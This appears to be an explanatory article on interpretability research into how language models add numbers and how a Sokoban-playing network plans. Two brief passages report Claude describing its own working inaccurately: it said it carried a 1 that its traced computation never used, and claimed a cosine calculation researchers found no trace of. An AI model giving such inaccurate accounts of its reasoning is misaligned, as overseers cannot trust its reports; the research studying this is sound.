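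A dial with ten marks, one for each digit, can give the last digit of a sum. The marks are 36 degrees apart, and the dial has a period of 10, which means that it returns to the same place every ten units and shows only a number's last digit. The number 36 is therefore at the mark for 6, or 216 degrees, and 59 is at the mark for 9, or 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees. The mark at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 36 + 59 = 95. The dial does not record the full turn, so the ten that a pupil would carry is lost.

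Dials with other periods show other things about the answer:

| Period | Degrees per unit | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of the angles | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 0 | 180 | 180 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72 | 72 | 288 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36 | 216 | 324 | 180 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 129.6 | 212.4 | 342 | Its last two digits are 95 |

The other dials are useful because neighbouring numbers on the dial with period 100 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 10 degrees would move the answer by almost three units. On the dial with period 10, the same error would leave the pointer closer to 5 than to any other digit. A network can therefore use the long periods to find roughly where the answer lies and the short ones to determine its last digit.

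A network does not store an angle in degrees. It stores two coordinates, the cosine and the sine, and simply adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles. One way to add the angles uses a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For the last digits of 36 and 59, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1, and the matching formula for the sine gives 0. The point (−1, 0) is at 180 degrees, where the 5 is.

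### From a rough answer to an exact one

These circular codes are called Fourier features, after Fourier analysis, which deals with waves that repeat at regular intervals. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for them in GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model with 48 layers. They first trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, with questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." It then got 99.74% of new sums right.

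The researchers worked out what the model would have answered if it had stopped after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the answers were usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. A model that retrieved a stored answer would be more likely to go straight to it. Later layers narrowed the answer down. For 15 + 93, which is 108, layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and other layers raised the scores of numbers ending in 8.

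To check that the model used these waves, the researchers filtered some of them out. They removed either the long-period waves or the short-period ones (about 10 or less) from the attention layers, from the other layers or from both. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to the following:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From the other layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
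| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes fit the idea that it computes both a rough answer and a last digit. Without long-period waves in the non-attention layers, its answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but their last digits were right. Without short-period waves in the attention layers, its answers were roughly right, off by less than 6.

The network learned the circular codes from ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network only on sums, starting from random values, it developed no short-period waves. It got 94.44% of answers right, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version of GPT-2 trained the same way got 53.95% right. When the researchers gave the smaller model the number codes from a model already trained on text, and started everything else from random values, it reached 100% in all five runs.

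Zhou and colleagues also looked at the errors of larger models whose internal workings they could not examine. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were multiples of 10, as were 87% of those made by Google's PaLM 2. The researchers take this as a hint that these models use Fourier features too. But a pupil who forgets to carry from the units column also gets an answer that is off by 10. Forgotten carries only make answers too small, so the direction of the models' errors might have helped to separate the two explanations, but the researchers report only the size of the errors.

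### The Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models that, unlike GPT-2-XL, had no special training in addition. Across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B scored 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each number as a position on four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line that represents size. A circle drawn out along a line makes a helix. They tested whether GPT-J uses this helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number and then replacing the model's activity for that number. Inserting the model's own activity for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Inserting only the helix raised it by 7.21, while a smooth curve with the same number of terms but no circles raised it by 3.09. A helix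 fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the real helix does not work merely because it has enough adjustable terms.

They then traced how GPT-J gets from two helices to an answer, a method they call the Clock algorithm:

1. The model represents each of the two numbers as a helix at that number's position in the text.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
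3. The non-attention parts of layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum.
4. Layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the score of the matching answer.

The third step does the adding, and Kantamneni and Tegmark understand it least. They suspect that the model uses something like the cosine formula, but they could not isolate the calculation. Researchers first proposed the Clock for one-layer networks that learned addition on a dial, and others later found a rival method, called Pizza, in some networks of the same kind. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods a large model uses. The helix for the sum accounted for less of the behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, by far the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two. They suggest this is because its layers are designed differently.

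### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, give a less orderly picture. They studied four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but concentrated on Llama 3 8B. They examined what individual neurons (single units in the non-attention layers) do, rather than how the model represents numbers. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in that layer, were enough to produce most of the model's correct answers to simple arithmetic problems.

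Many of these neurons followed simple rules. For example, one was highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of all the answers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers was even, when the result left a particular remainder or when the two numbers were the same. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side in no particular order.

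For 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the scores of all answers in the nineties, another the scores of all odd numbers, and a third the scores of all multiples of 5. No single neuron identifies 95, but it is the only answer whose score all three raise.

If this account is right, switching off one kind of neuron should reduce accuracy most on the problems its rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues found that it did. Accuracy on those problems started at about 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points, while accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still got most of the answers right, presumably because other heuristics supported them. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers instead switched off neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a given problem. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, even in versions from early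 in training.

On problems the model got wrong, its heuristic neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker than on problems it got right, partly because some neurons failed to respond to problems that their rule should cover. The mistakes did not come from a lack of relevant heuristics, since on average more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

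Nikankin and colleagues think the Fourier account describes only part of a more complex mechanism, but the two accounts may largely describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads the dial with period 10 and responds most strongly at 180 degrees will be active for every sum that ends in 5, so it will look like a heuristic about remainders. A neuron that reads the straight line will respond to large or small answers, and one that reads the dial with period 100 will respond to a range of answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that waves with their four periods describe the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons well. When they replaced the real inputs to these neurons with the fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance those neurons contributed.

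Switching neurons off cannot show which account is right either. If a neuron responds most to sums that end in 5, switching it off will reduce accuracy most on those sums, whether the neuron implements a separate rule or is part of the Clock.

The Clock and bag-of-heuristics accounts differ on whether a single procedure organises the neurons. Researchers would have to find the step that combines the angles to show that one does. The bag includes rules that the Clock does not need, such as those for two identical numbers, which is evidence against a single procedure. GPT-J also gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, which a general procedure should not do, but this is weaker evidence because imprecise angles might cause such errors.

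Under either account, these models are not strongly equivalent to a pupil who adds in columns, because neither account includes a step in which the model stores a carry and then uses it to find the tens. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that process single digits might add differently. All four models they studied combine several digits into one token, while the school method depends on treating digits separately.

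Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the heuristics depend on notation by giving three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as stories. A small core of heuristic neurons was important in all three forms. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction. This shows that the same neurons can deliver the answer in every form. It is weaker evidence that the model does the same calculation in each form, because activity copied from late in a successful run may already contain the answer.

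*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) found a similar independence from wording in five models. The parts of the models that mattered for arithmetic were much the same for digits and for number words, and largely separate from those that mattered for grammar. People show a comparable separation. The paper cites patients with severe damage to their grammatical abilities who could still do arithmetic. This shared separation leaves open whether people and models do arithmetic by the same steps.

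### What Claude 3.5 Haiku does with 36 + 59

The most detailed account of how a language model does a single sum comes from Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed a method for describing a model's activity using units that often correspond to recognisable ideas. Lindsey and colleagues used it to follow the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

The first path estimates the size of the answer. Units that respond to adding a number near 57 feed into units that respond to adding a number near 36 to one near 60. These activate units for a sum near 92. The second path deals only with last digits. Units for a number that ends in 9 feed into units for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and these activate units for a sum that ends in 5.

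Together, the estimate of 92 and the last digit of 5 are enough to give 95, which is 3 away from 92, while the next closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is 7 away. The estimate can be quite rough, since anything between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer. In the school method, the carried 1 makes the answer 95 instead of 85, but the model needs no separate carry because its estimate already rules out 85.

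This resembles what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL, where long-period waves gave the rough size of the sum and short-period waves gave its last digit. A person could use the same method by judging that 36 + 59 is a little over 90 and noticing that 6 and 9 give a final 5. But people would normally do the two steps one after the other, and few would call this their usual way to add.

The unit for adding 6 and 9 also works in texts that contain no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the unit with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The same unit was active in a table of astronomical observations. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that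 one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not help in either case. Researchers don't yet know how such texts lead the model to add.

The model can also use a sum without stating it. In (4 + 5) × 3, the units for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. But other units respond to the multiplication that follows, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27.

Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had carried the 1, which does not match how it computed the sum. When Lindsey and colleagues repeated the tracing on the conversation in which they asked for an explanation, they found the same two paths leading to 95. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, whereas training directly shaped how it adds, with no explanation to copy. The model's account is therefore poor evidence of how it adds, though it is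 good evidence of how people say they add.

### Why long sums go wrong

A rough estimate and the last digit are enough to solve two-digit sums, but they don't determine the many middle digits of longer ones. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) tested four small open models on adding numbers with one to six digits. Accuracy ranged from 60.61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 97.29% for Llama 3 8B. None of the four is a leading model of 2026.

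In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) investigated why such errors occur. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 10,000 problems, each asking for the sum of three ten-digit numbers. The model reads and writes one digit at a time, and it had to start its answer without writing out any working first. Very few people could do such a sum in their heads, so the model's errors do not put it below human level on this task.

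The researchers explain the errors with a quantity they call the carry potential. For any column, it measures how much the columns to the right add up to, counted in units of that column:

carry potential = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding the carry potential down to a whole number gives the correct carry.

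In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 2 + 9 + 3 = 14, and the units to 3 + 2 + 6 = 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds add up to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, and the carry makes 6, the first digit of 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some random error and then rounds the estimate down. If the true value is 1.51, the model still uses the correct carry of 1 as long as its estimate stays between 1 and 2. But if the true value is 1.98, a small upward error can take the estimate past 2, so the model uses a carry of 2 and writes a digit that is one too high. If it is 2.02, a small downward error can make the digit one too low.

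If the random error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of a mistake is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of the carry potential after the decimal point, and Q(z) is the chance that a value on a bell curve lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The first term is the risk of rounding to a carry that is too low, and the second the risk of one that is too high. The researchers estimated σ at about 0.05 for sums of three numbers. At a carry potential of 1.51, both thresholds are about ten standard deviations away, so mistakes should almost never happen. At 1.90 the formula gives a risk of about 2%, and at 1.98 about 34%.

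The model's mistakes followed this pattern, as they were frequent when the carry potential was close to a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two. The formula accounted for 80% of the variation in how often the model was off by one. The estimate of σ rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. When σ is 0.25, even a carry potential exactly halfway between two whole numbers should lead to a mistake about 5% of the time.

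In one example that the researchers print, the model had to add 651,507,672,825, 369,229,089,834 and 294,552,136,401. The correct total is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. Its first wrong digit is in the millions column, where it put 9 instead of 8. The digits to the right of that column add up to 899,060, so the carry potential was about 0.9. The correct carry was 0, but the model wrote the digit that a carry of 1 would have given.

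Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's last-layer activity along the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2. A push of 0.1 corrected a wrong digit with a carry potential of 1.96, while correct digits with carry potentials of 1.62 and 2.36 changed only after pushes of about 0.5. These were a few selected examples, but they changed as the account predicts.

The same study suggests that the model has more trouble with carries than with adding the digits in a column. The researchers trained probes to read the column total and the carry potential from the model's activity, then calculated each digit from the two readings. This gave the right digit 86.7% of the time, about as often as the model itself. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they replaced the estimated carry with the true one, compared with 90.5% when they replaced only the column total.

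Two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, showed similar patterns. But the account fits the middle columns better than the first and last, and some of the model's mistakes did not involve carries. The researchers also have not traced the circuit that estimates the carry potential, so the account is less complete than the one for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### How human slips differ

People who add in columns may recall the wrong single-digit sum, answer with the product instead (54 for 6 + 9), misalign the columns or forget a carry. A forgotten carry makes the next digit one too low. Qwen3-4B makes the same error when it underestimates the carry potential, so a single wrong answer may not show which of the two procedures produced it.

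Over many sums, a model that estimates the carry potential should make a different pattern of mistakes from a pupil who carries column by column. Take, for example, the first digits of 4,998 + 5,001 and 4,998 + 5,002. The carry potential for the thousands column is 0.999 in the first sum, so nothing carries, and exactly 1 in the second, so 1 carries. The model would find both sums hard because both are at or near the threshold. The pupil has no carries to remember in the first sum and three in the second, so should make more mistakes in the second.

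The mistakes should also differ in direction, because a forgetful pupil leaves out carries, whereas Qwen3-4B also adds unneeded ones. If a pupil did add an extra 1 to the millions column, the other columns would still be right, so the total would be exactly a million too high. In the printed example, the model's total was 101,000 too high because some of the later digits were also wrong.

These are predictions, because Wen and colleagues did not test people on their sums. If they hold, the model would not be weakly equivalent to someone who adds in columns, even if both got the same number of sums right.

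The comparison also shows that the school method keeps small errors from building up, as they do in an estimate that covers all the columns at once. Before moving on to the next column, the pupil reduces everything to its right to an exact whole number, the carry.

### Networks that keep a carry

Neural networks can represent a carry explicitly. Yan trained probes on Llama 3 8B while it added three-digit numbers, and by about layer 19 of 32 the probes could identify almost perfectly which columns produced a carry. But the total became readable at about the same depth, so the probes do not show that the model works out the carries first, or that it uses them at all.

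Small networks trained to do arithmetic provide clearer evidence. Yan cites Kruthoff (2024), who found that a transformer with only two layers can learn to add up columns and handle the carries across its layers. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) studied the multiplication of two four-digit numbers, which involves larger carries. Their network had 4.8 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as Qwen3-4B, and had to give the answer without writing out any intermediate steps.

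Putting a space between the digits made the networks far more accurate. Three networks given spaced digits got 89%, 80% and 78% of new problems right, while a network given digits without spaces got 1%. The researchers suggest that a space gives the network a position it doesn't need for anything else, where it can prepare the next digit.

At these positions the network represented the carry as an angle. Carries in multiplication can be as large as 30, and in the middle layers the activity for one column formed a ring, ordered by the size of the carry. To test whether the network used the ring, the researchers took the activity at that position from a problem with a carry of 5 and inserted it into one with a carry of 10. In up to 84% of cases the network then wrote the digit that a carry of 5 would give. Because the researchers had matched the problems so that the other digits in the column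 added up to the same amount, the test cannot show whether the position holds the carry itself or the column's total including the carry.

Satariyan and colleagues consider their result compatible with the account that large models add using a bag of heuristics. Nothing in the text large models learn from forces them to keep track of carries, whereas the network in this study had a layout and a set of problems that rewarded tracking them. Even so, most of the network's remaining mistakes were off by one, like those of Qwen3-4B.

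A network can also add perfectly without carrying. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes one with every parameter set by hand. It has 95 parameters, or as few as 36, depending on how they are counted. Its attention layer multiplies each digit by the right power of ten and keeps a running total. The network then writes the answer one digit at a time, each time picking the largest digit that fits and subtracting that digit's place value from the total. For 36 + 59, the total is 95, so it writes 9 for the tens, subtracts 90 and writes the remaining 5 for the units.

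This works only because the total is extremely precise. The network has to hold eleven digits in a single number, while the usual format keeps about seven, so the author used one with twice the storage. Qwen3-4B seems to make errors because it estimates a similar quantity much less precisely. The author doubts that ordinary training would find the hand-built solution, partly because its very large internal values would make training unstable.

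### Written working and code

Most of these experiments made the model answer immediately. With a chain of thought, it can add as a pupil does on paper, starting with the units, writing down each digit and carry, and putting the answer together at the end. Each carry is then written as a token for exactly 0, 1 or 2, rather than held as an approximate value such as 1.98. Later forward passes use the exact value, so small errors in one column need not spread to the next. When Satariyan and colleagues let their multiplication network write out its working, it reached 100% accuracy.

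Writing the answer backwards can help in a similar way. According to the hand-built adder's creator, a small network designed by OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this. It produces the units first, as a pupil does, so it has each carry when it needs it.

A model that writes out columns in this way and relies on what it has written uses the same procedure as the pupil, at least for the columns and carries. Within each column, it may still add 6 and 9 with angles or heuristics, where an adult would recall 15. It may also write down steps that it does not rely on. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude computed the square root of 64 as a step towards finding the square root of 0.64. For the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one.

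A model that can run code does not need to do the addition itself. It can write the sum in Python, which adds whole numbers of any length exactly, and copy out the result. It can still miscopy numbers or choose the wrong ones to add, but the length of the sum hardly matters. Its score on an addition test therefore depends on whether it is allowed to run code, just as a person's score depends on whether they are allowed a calculator.

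## Planning learned by trial and error in a Sokoban agent

Planning means representing future actions or states in a way that affects the present choice. A driver who changes lanes because she wants to leave the motorway in two miles is planning, while one who brakes because the car in front has braked is reacting to the present state. Someone who starts driving to the office on a day off is acting from habit, repeating what has worked before without representing where it leads.

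Search is more demanding than planning alone because it requires comparing alternatives. A driver who compares the motorway with the coast road is searching, but one who knows only one way home can plan the trip without search.

Researchers often cannot tell planning from habit by behaviour alone. With enough practice, a driver could have a habit for every junction and reach the right exit every time without planning. To show planning, they need to observe choices they would not expect from habit, or examine the system's internal workings. Researchers have mostly used the first kind of evidence with people, and both kinds with an agent that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban.

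### How people plan

People cannot consider every future, because the number of possible sequences of moves grows exponentially with their length. With two options at each step, there are 8 sequences of three moves but 256 of eight. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied how people cope with this. Their subjects moved between six states by pressing one of two keys. Each move brought a gain or a loss, and subjects tried to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves. On half the trials, they had to choose the whole sequence before moving.

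A model that looked ahead to the end of every sequence predicted 77% of the subjects' choices. Adding a chance that the model would stop looking ahead at each step improved the fit, and this version did far better than a habit model that learned only from past rewards. The subjects were therefore planning, though not always to the end of the sequence.

Subjects tended to stop considering a sequence of moves as soon as it reached a large loss, which researchers call pruning, after the branches of a decision tree. This did not hurt one group's results, because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. For two other groups, a larger gain sometimes followed the loss, and they often missed it. They did better when few moves remained, so they seem to have pruned most when they had the most moves to plan.

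Practice increases how far ahead people plan, at least in some games. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. They modelled each player as a search program that makes human-like mistakes. The program scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and explores the most promising moves first. It discards moves that look bad and overlooks some features at random, as an inattentive person might. After being fitted to 40 players, the model correctly predicted 41% of the moves left out of the fitting. In a separate experiment, people also tended to look at the squares that the model's search covered.

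Thirty other people then played for five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their playing strength by 90 points on the Elo scale, best known from chess. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players did not get better at judging positions. Depth also increased with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

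The increase in planning depth is more trustworthy than the depth estimates themselves. The model gave depths of four to six moves, more than players said they looked ahead and more than earlier studies had found, partly because it often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. A version that stops sooner gives lower depths, but they still rise with practice. Deeper planning also does not guarantee better play. People given 20 seconds per move instead of 5 planned further ahead but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more.

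Beginners seem to look very few moves ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026), Collins, Zhang and colleagues asked 238 people to judge the likely outcome of board games they had never played. A model that looks one move ahead and simulates about six games accounted for 81% of the variation in their judgements, compared with 65% for a model that looks about five moves ahead.

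People also shorten a problem by dividing it into subgoals. Wei Ji Ma, one of the four-in-a-row researchers, and his co-authors describe how people reason backwards from a goal. To push a box to the right, for example, you have to get to its left side, and to get there you may first have to move another box. Chains of this kind explained most of the actions people took in long puzzles. Binder (2025) considers whether people set only one or a few subgoals at a time, which would save them from dividing up the entire task.

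### People and Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small maze and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. A careless move can make a puzzle unsolvable many moves before the player notices.

For *Human Problem Solving*, Jarušek and Pelánek (2010) put 35 puzzles with four boxes each on a website, where 294 people solved at least one. The puzzles were similar in size and layout, but their median solving times ranged from one minute to almost an hour. The puzzle could no longer be solved from 74% of the configurations a player could reach, but people spent only 14.5% of their time in these, because they usually noticed they were stuck fairly soon and restarted.

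Players spent most of their time far from the solution. Many difficult puzzles had a bottleneck, a small set of configurations on the way to the solution, and people who got through it usually finished quickly. A program that tries every possibility can immediately solve some small puzzles that take people hours, but people could solve some puzzles that the best programs of 2010 could not.

### A network with no planner built in

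In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a network that learned to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, with no simulator or search program built in. It received a small penalty for every step, a reward for each box on a target and a larger reward for finishing the level.

The network's design suits a game played on a grid. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares. The network updates every square's numbers with the same kernels, which are small grids of weights that set how much a square and its immediate neighbours contribute. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. It carries the results over to the next move, so it can continue an unfinished calculation.

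Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more puzzles when they gave it extra time at the start by repeatedly showing it the opening position without carrying out its moves. This and its ability to handle different numbers of boxes suggested that it was planning. But a network with many heuristics might behave the same way, so other researchers examined this network's internal workings.

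### Reading and changing the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of planning than the one above. It requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the plans influence its actions.

The researchers first used one probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it at any later point and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square again and, if so, from which side it would next do so. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer kept for that square. The probes did far better than others that received the board itself, so the network had already computed much of this information. Giving the probes the numbers for neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, which suggests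 that the network stores each part of the plan at the square concerned.

When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. Sometimes a direct route appeared first, and a longer one that avoided an obstacle then replaced it. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate.

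To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one, either for walking to the boxes or for pushing the last box to its target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers changed its activity so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the first square of the long route read as the direction to take. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route and solved 98.8% of the walking puzzles and 80.6% of the pushing puzzles. With random changes of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

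These puzzles were simple, and the 200 of each type were rotated and mirrored copies of 25 originals. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on their own copy of the network, using standard puzzles that require long plans. Changing the planned direction of a box changed what the agent did in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried every other direction and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck. Changing the planned direction of the agent itself worked 7% of the time, or 21% on the more generous count. The plan for the boxes therefore seems to guide the agent more than the plan for its own steps.

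The plan also extends far ahead. The probes correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually found a better one and followed it.

### How the network builds a route

Probes can show what a network represents, but not how it computes those representations. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of that computation through the network's weights. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 store parts of future paths. A "box-down" channel, for instance, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box down.

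Erasing what these 59 path channels had carried over from earlier calculations reduced the share of puzzles solved by 58%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41%. The researchers could also control the agent more reliably through the path channels than through the probes, because the probes relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

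A small puzzle, simplified from one that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, shows how the procedure works. A box has to move two squares down and two to the right, and a wall fills the square in the middle. The squares around this block are open, so the agent can walk to any side of the box. There are two shortest routes:

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Box: push down or right | Push right | Push down |
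| Middle row | Push down | Wall | Push down |
| Bottom row | Push right | Push right | Target |

1. **Starting the routes.** The network activates the down and right channels on the box's square. It also activates the down channel just above the target and the right channel just to its left, since a box could arrive from either side.
2. **Extending them.** Kernels spread this activity along each route. If the down channel is active on the box's square, a forward kernel activates it on the square below. Backward kernels extend the other end of the route away from the target. Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which allows a route to turn a corner. Because they are weaker, routes tend to go straight on wherever they can.
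3. **Stopping.** Walls and targets contribute negative values, which prevent a route from running into a wall or past the target.
4. **Choosing.** Both routes are now present. On the box's square, the down and right channels suppress each other, so the stronger one grows and the other fades. In the original puzzle down won, because the network's weights slightly favour it, and the matter was settled by the end of the second step.
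5. **Moving.** To push the box down, the agent has to stand above it. The network copies the box's route into the channels for the agent's own movements, shifted up by one square, and adds a path from the agent to the box. Other channels pick out the move for the square where the agent is standing.

After each push, the network receives the box's new position as input, and this cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

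The researchers checked the fourth step by removing the connections between the down and right channels in a similar puzzle. Both routes then stayed active. Some puzzles require two boxes to cross the same square in different directions, so the suppression could erase a push the agent needs later. The network avoids this by keeping the later push in separate long-term channels, which do not take part in the competition. Once the first box has passed, the later push moves into the short-term channels.

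### Abandoning a dead end

Suppose a second wall fills the middle square of the bottom row, blocking the route that starts by going down. The wall produces a negative value at the end of that route, and the kernels that extend routes carry this value back, square by square, towards the box. The down channel weakens at the box, and the route that starts by going right replaces the blocked one.

Taufeeque and colleagues observed this process in a larger puzzle, where a route growing backwards from the target ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back to the last fork, and the network tried the other branch and found the solution. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned to push the box straight through it. They repeated this intervention in 512 puzzles, at moments when part of a plan was about to collapse next to a negative value.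 It saved that part of the plan in 85% of cases for the long-term channels, but only 49% for the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

Although its training was model-free, the network has in effect learned some rules of Sokoban that nobody built into it. The kernels encode where a push will take a box and the negative values encode where the box cannot go, which together form part of a simulator.

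### Pacing, and larger puzzles

The agent often walks in a circle at the start of a puzzle without touching a box, even though every step carries a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues argued in 2024 that training had encouraged this because the agent has no other way to wait while its plan improves.

Several findings support the idea that the agent circles to gain time to plan. Most of the circles began within the first five steps, when a wrong push can do the most harm. On hard puzzles, the probes' score for predicting the agent's moves was 51% when a circle began, compared with 68% at similar times when the agent was not circling. The score then rose about 60% faster per step during circles. Giving the agent six free steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. Agents trained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty than walking replaced some of their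 circling with standing still. However, some circles are probably accidents, and a probe could barely detect from the network's activity whether the agent was circling.

The extra time helps mainly by preventing early errors. Six free steps increased the success rate on medium-difficulty puzzles by 4.7%. Without them, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in the puzzles it solved only with the extra time.

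All the training puzzles measured 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, and the network's final layer cannot accept any other size. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer with simple probes, the rest of the network could handle larger boards, some three to four times the area of the training puzzles. But it solved only 64 of 484 puzzles that were larger in both dimensions, and fewer than half of the puzzles that were no larger than the training ones. Many of these puzzles came from collections made for human players. The network solved 87% of a set designed for children but none of the 50 puzzles in a set named "Sokoban".

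The kernels' behavior explains some of the network's failures. On long routes the activity fades before the two ends can meet, so the network failed on zigzag corridors larger than 15 by 15. When researchers in the 2025 study strengthened the relevant kernels by 20%, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. Strengthening them too much made the plans chaotic. A general procedure for finding routes would not depend on distance in this way, but the fix suggests that the network had learned the right steps and failed only because the activity faded before it could repeat them enough times.

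### Does the agent search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They could not find several plans at once, or a value attached to each plan. The time the network needed was also unrelated to how much work a standard search program did on the same puzzle. Their later study did find competing routes, as in the example above, and a mechanism that picks one of them.

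The network therefore searches in the sense used here, at least in some puzzles. A conventional program would add up the expected rewards and choose the shorter route, since every step carries a penalty, but this network seems to choose the route that connects first. To test this, the researchers started it off with two partly completed routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route had two squares missing, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. Short routes normally connect first, so the network usually chooses the same route as it would by comparing lengths.

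The network acquired its search procedure early, with the mutual suppression between directions in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four other networks trained from different starting values developed similar channels and kernels. These findings also bear on whether training would find efficient search procedures at all, which some people still doubted in 2020.

### Is this the human way of planning?

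The agent plans in the sense defined above, because it represents future pushes and those representations change what it does. There is also reasonable evidence that it evaluates routes, as Bush and colleagues require, since its representation of a route weakens when the route runs into an obstacle. But it mostly evaluates whether a route is possible, and much less how good the route is.

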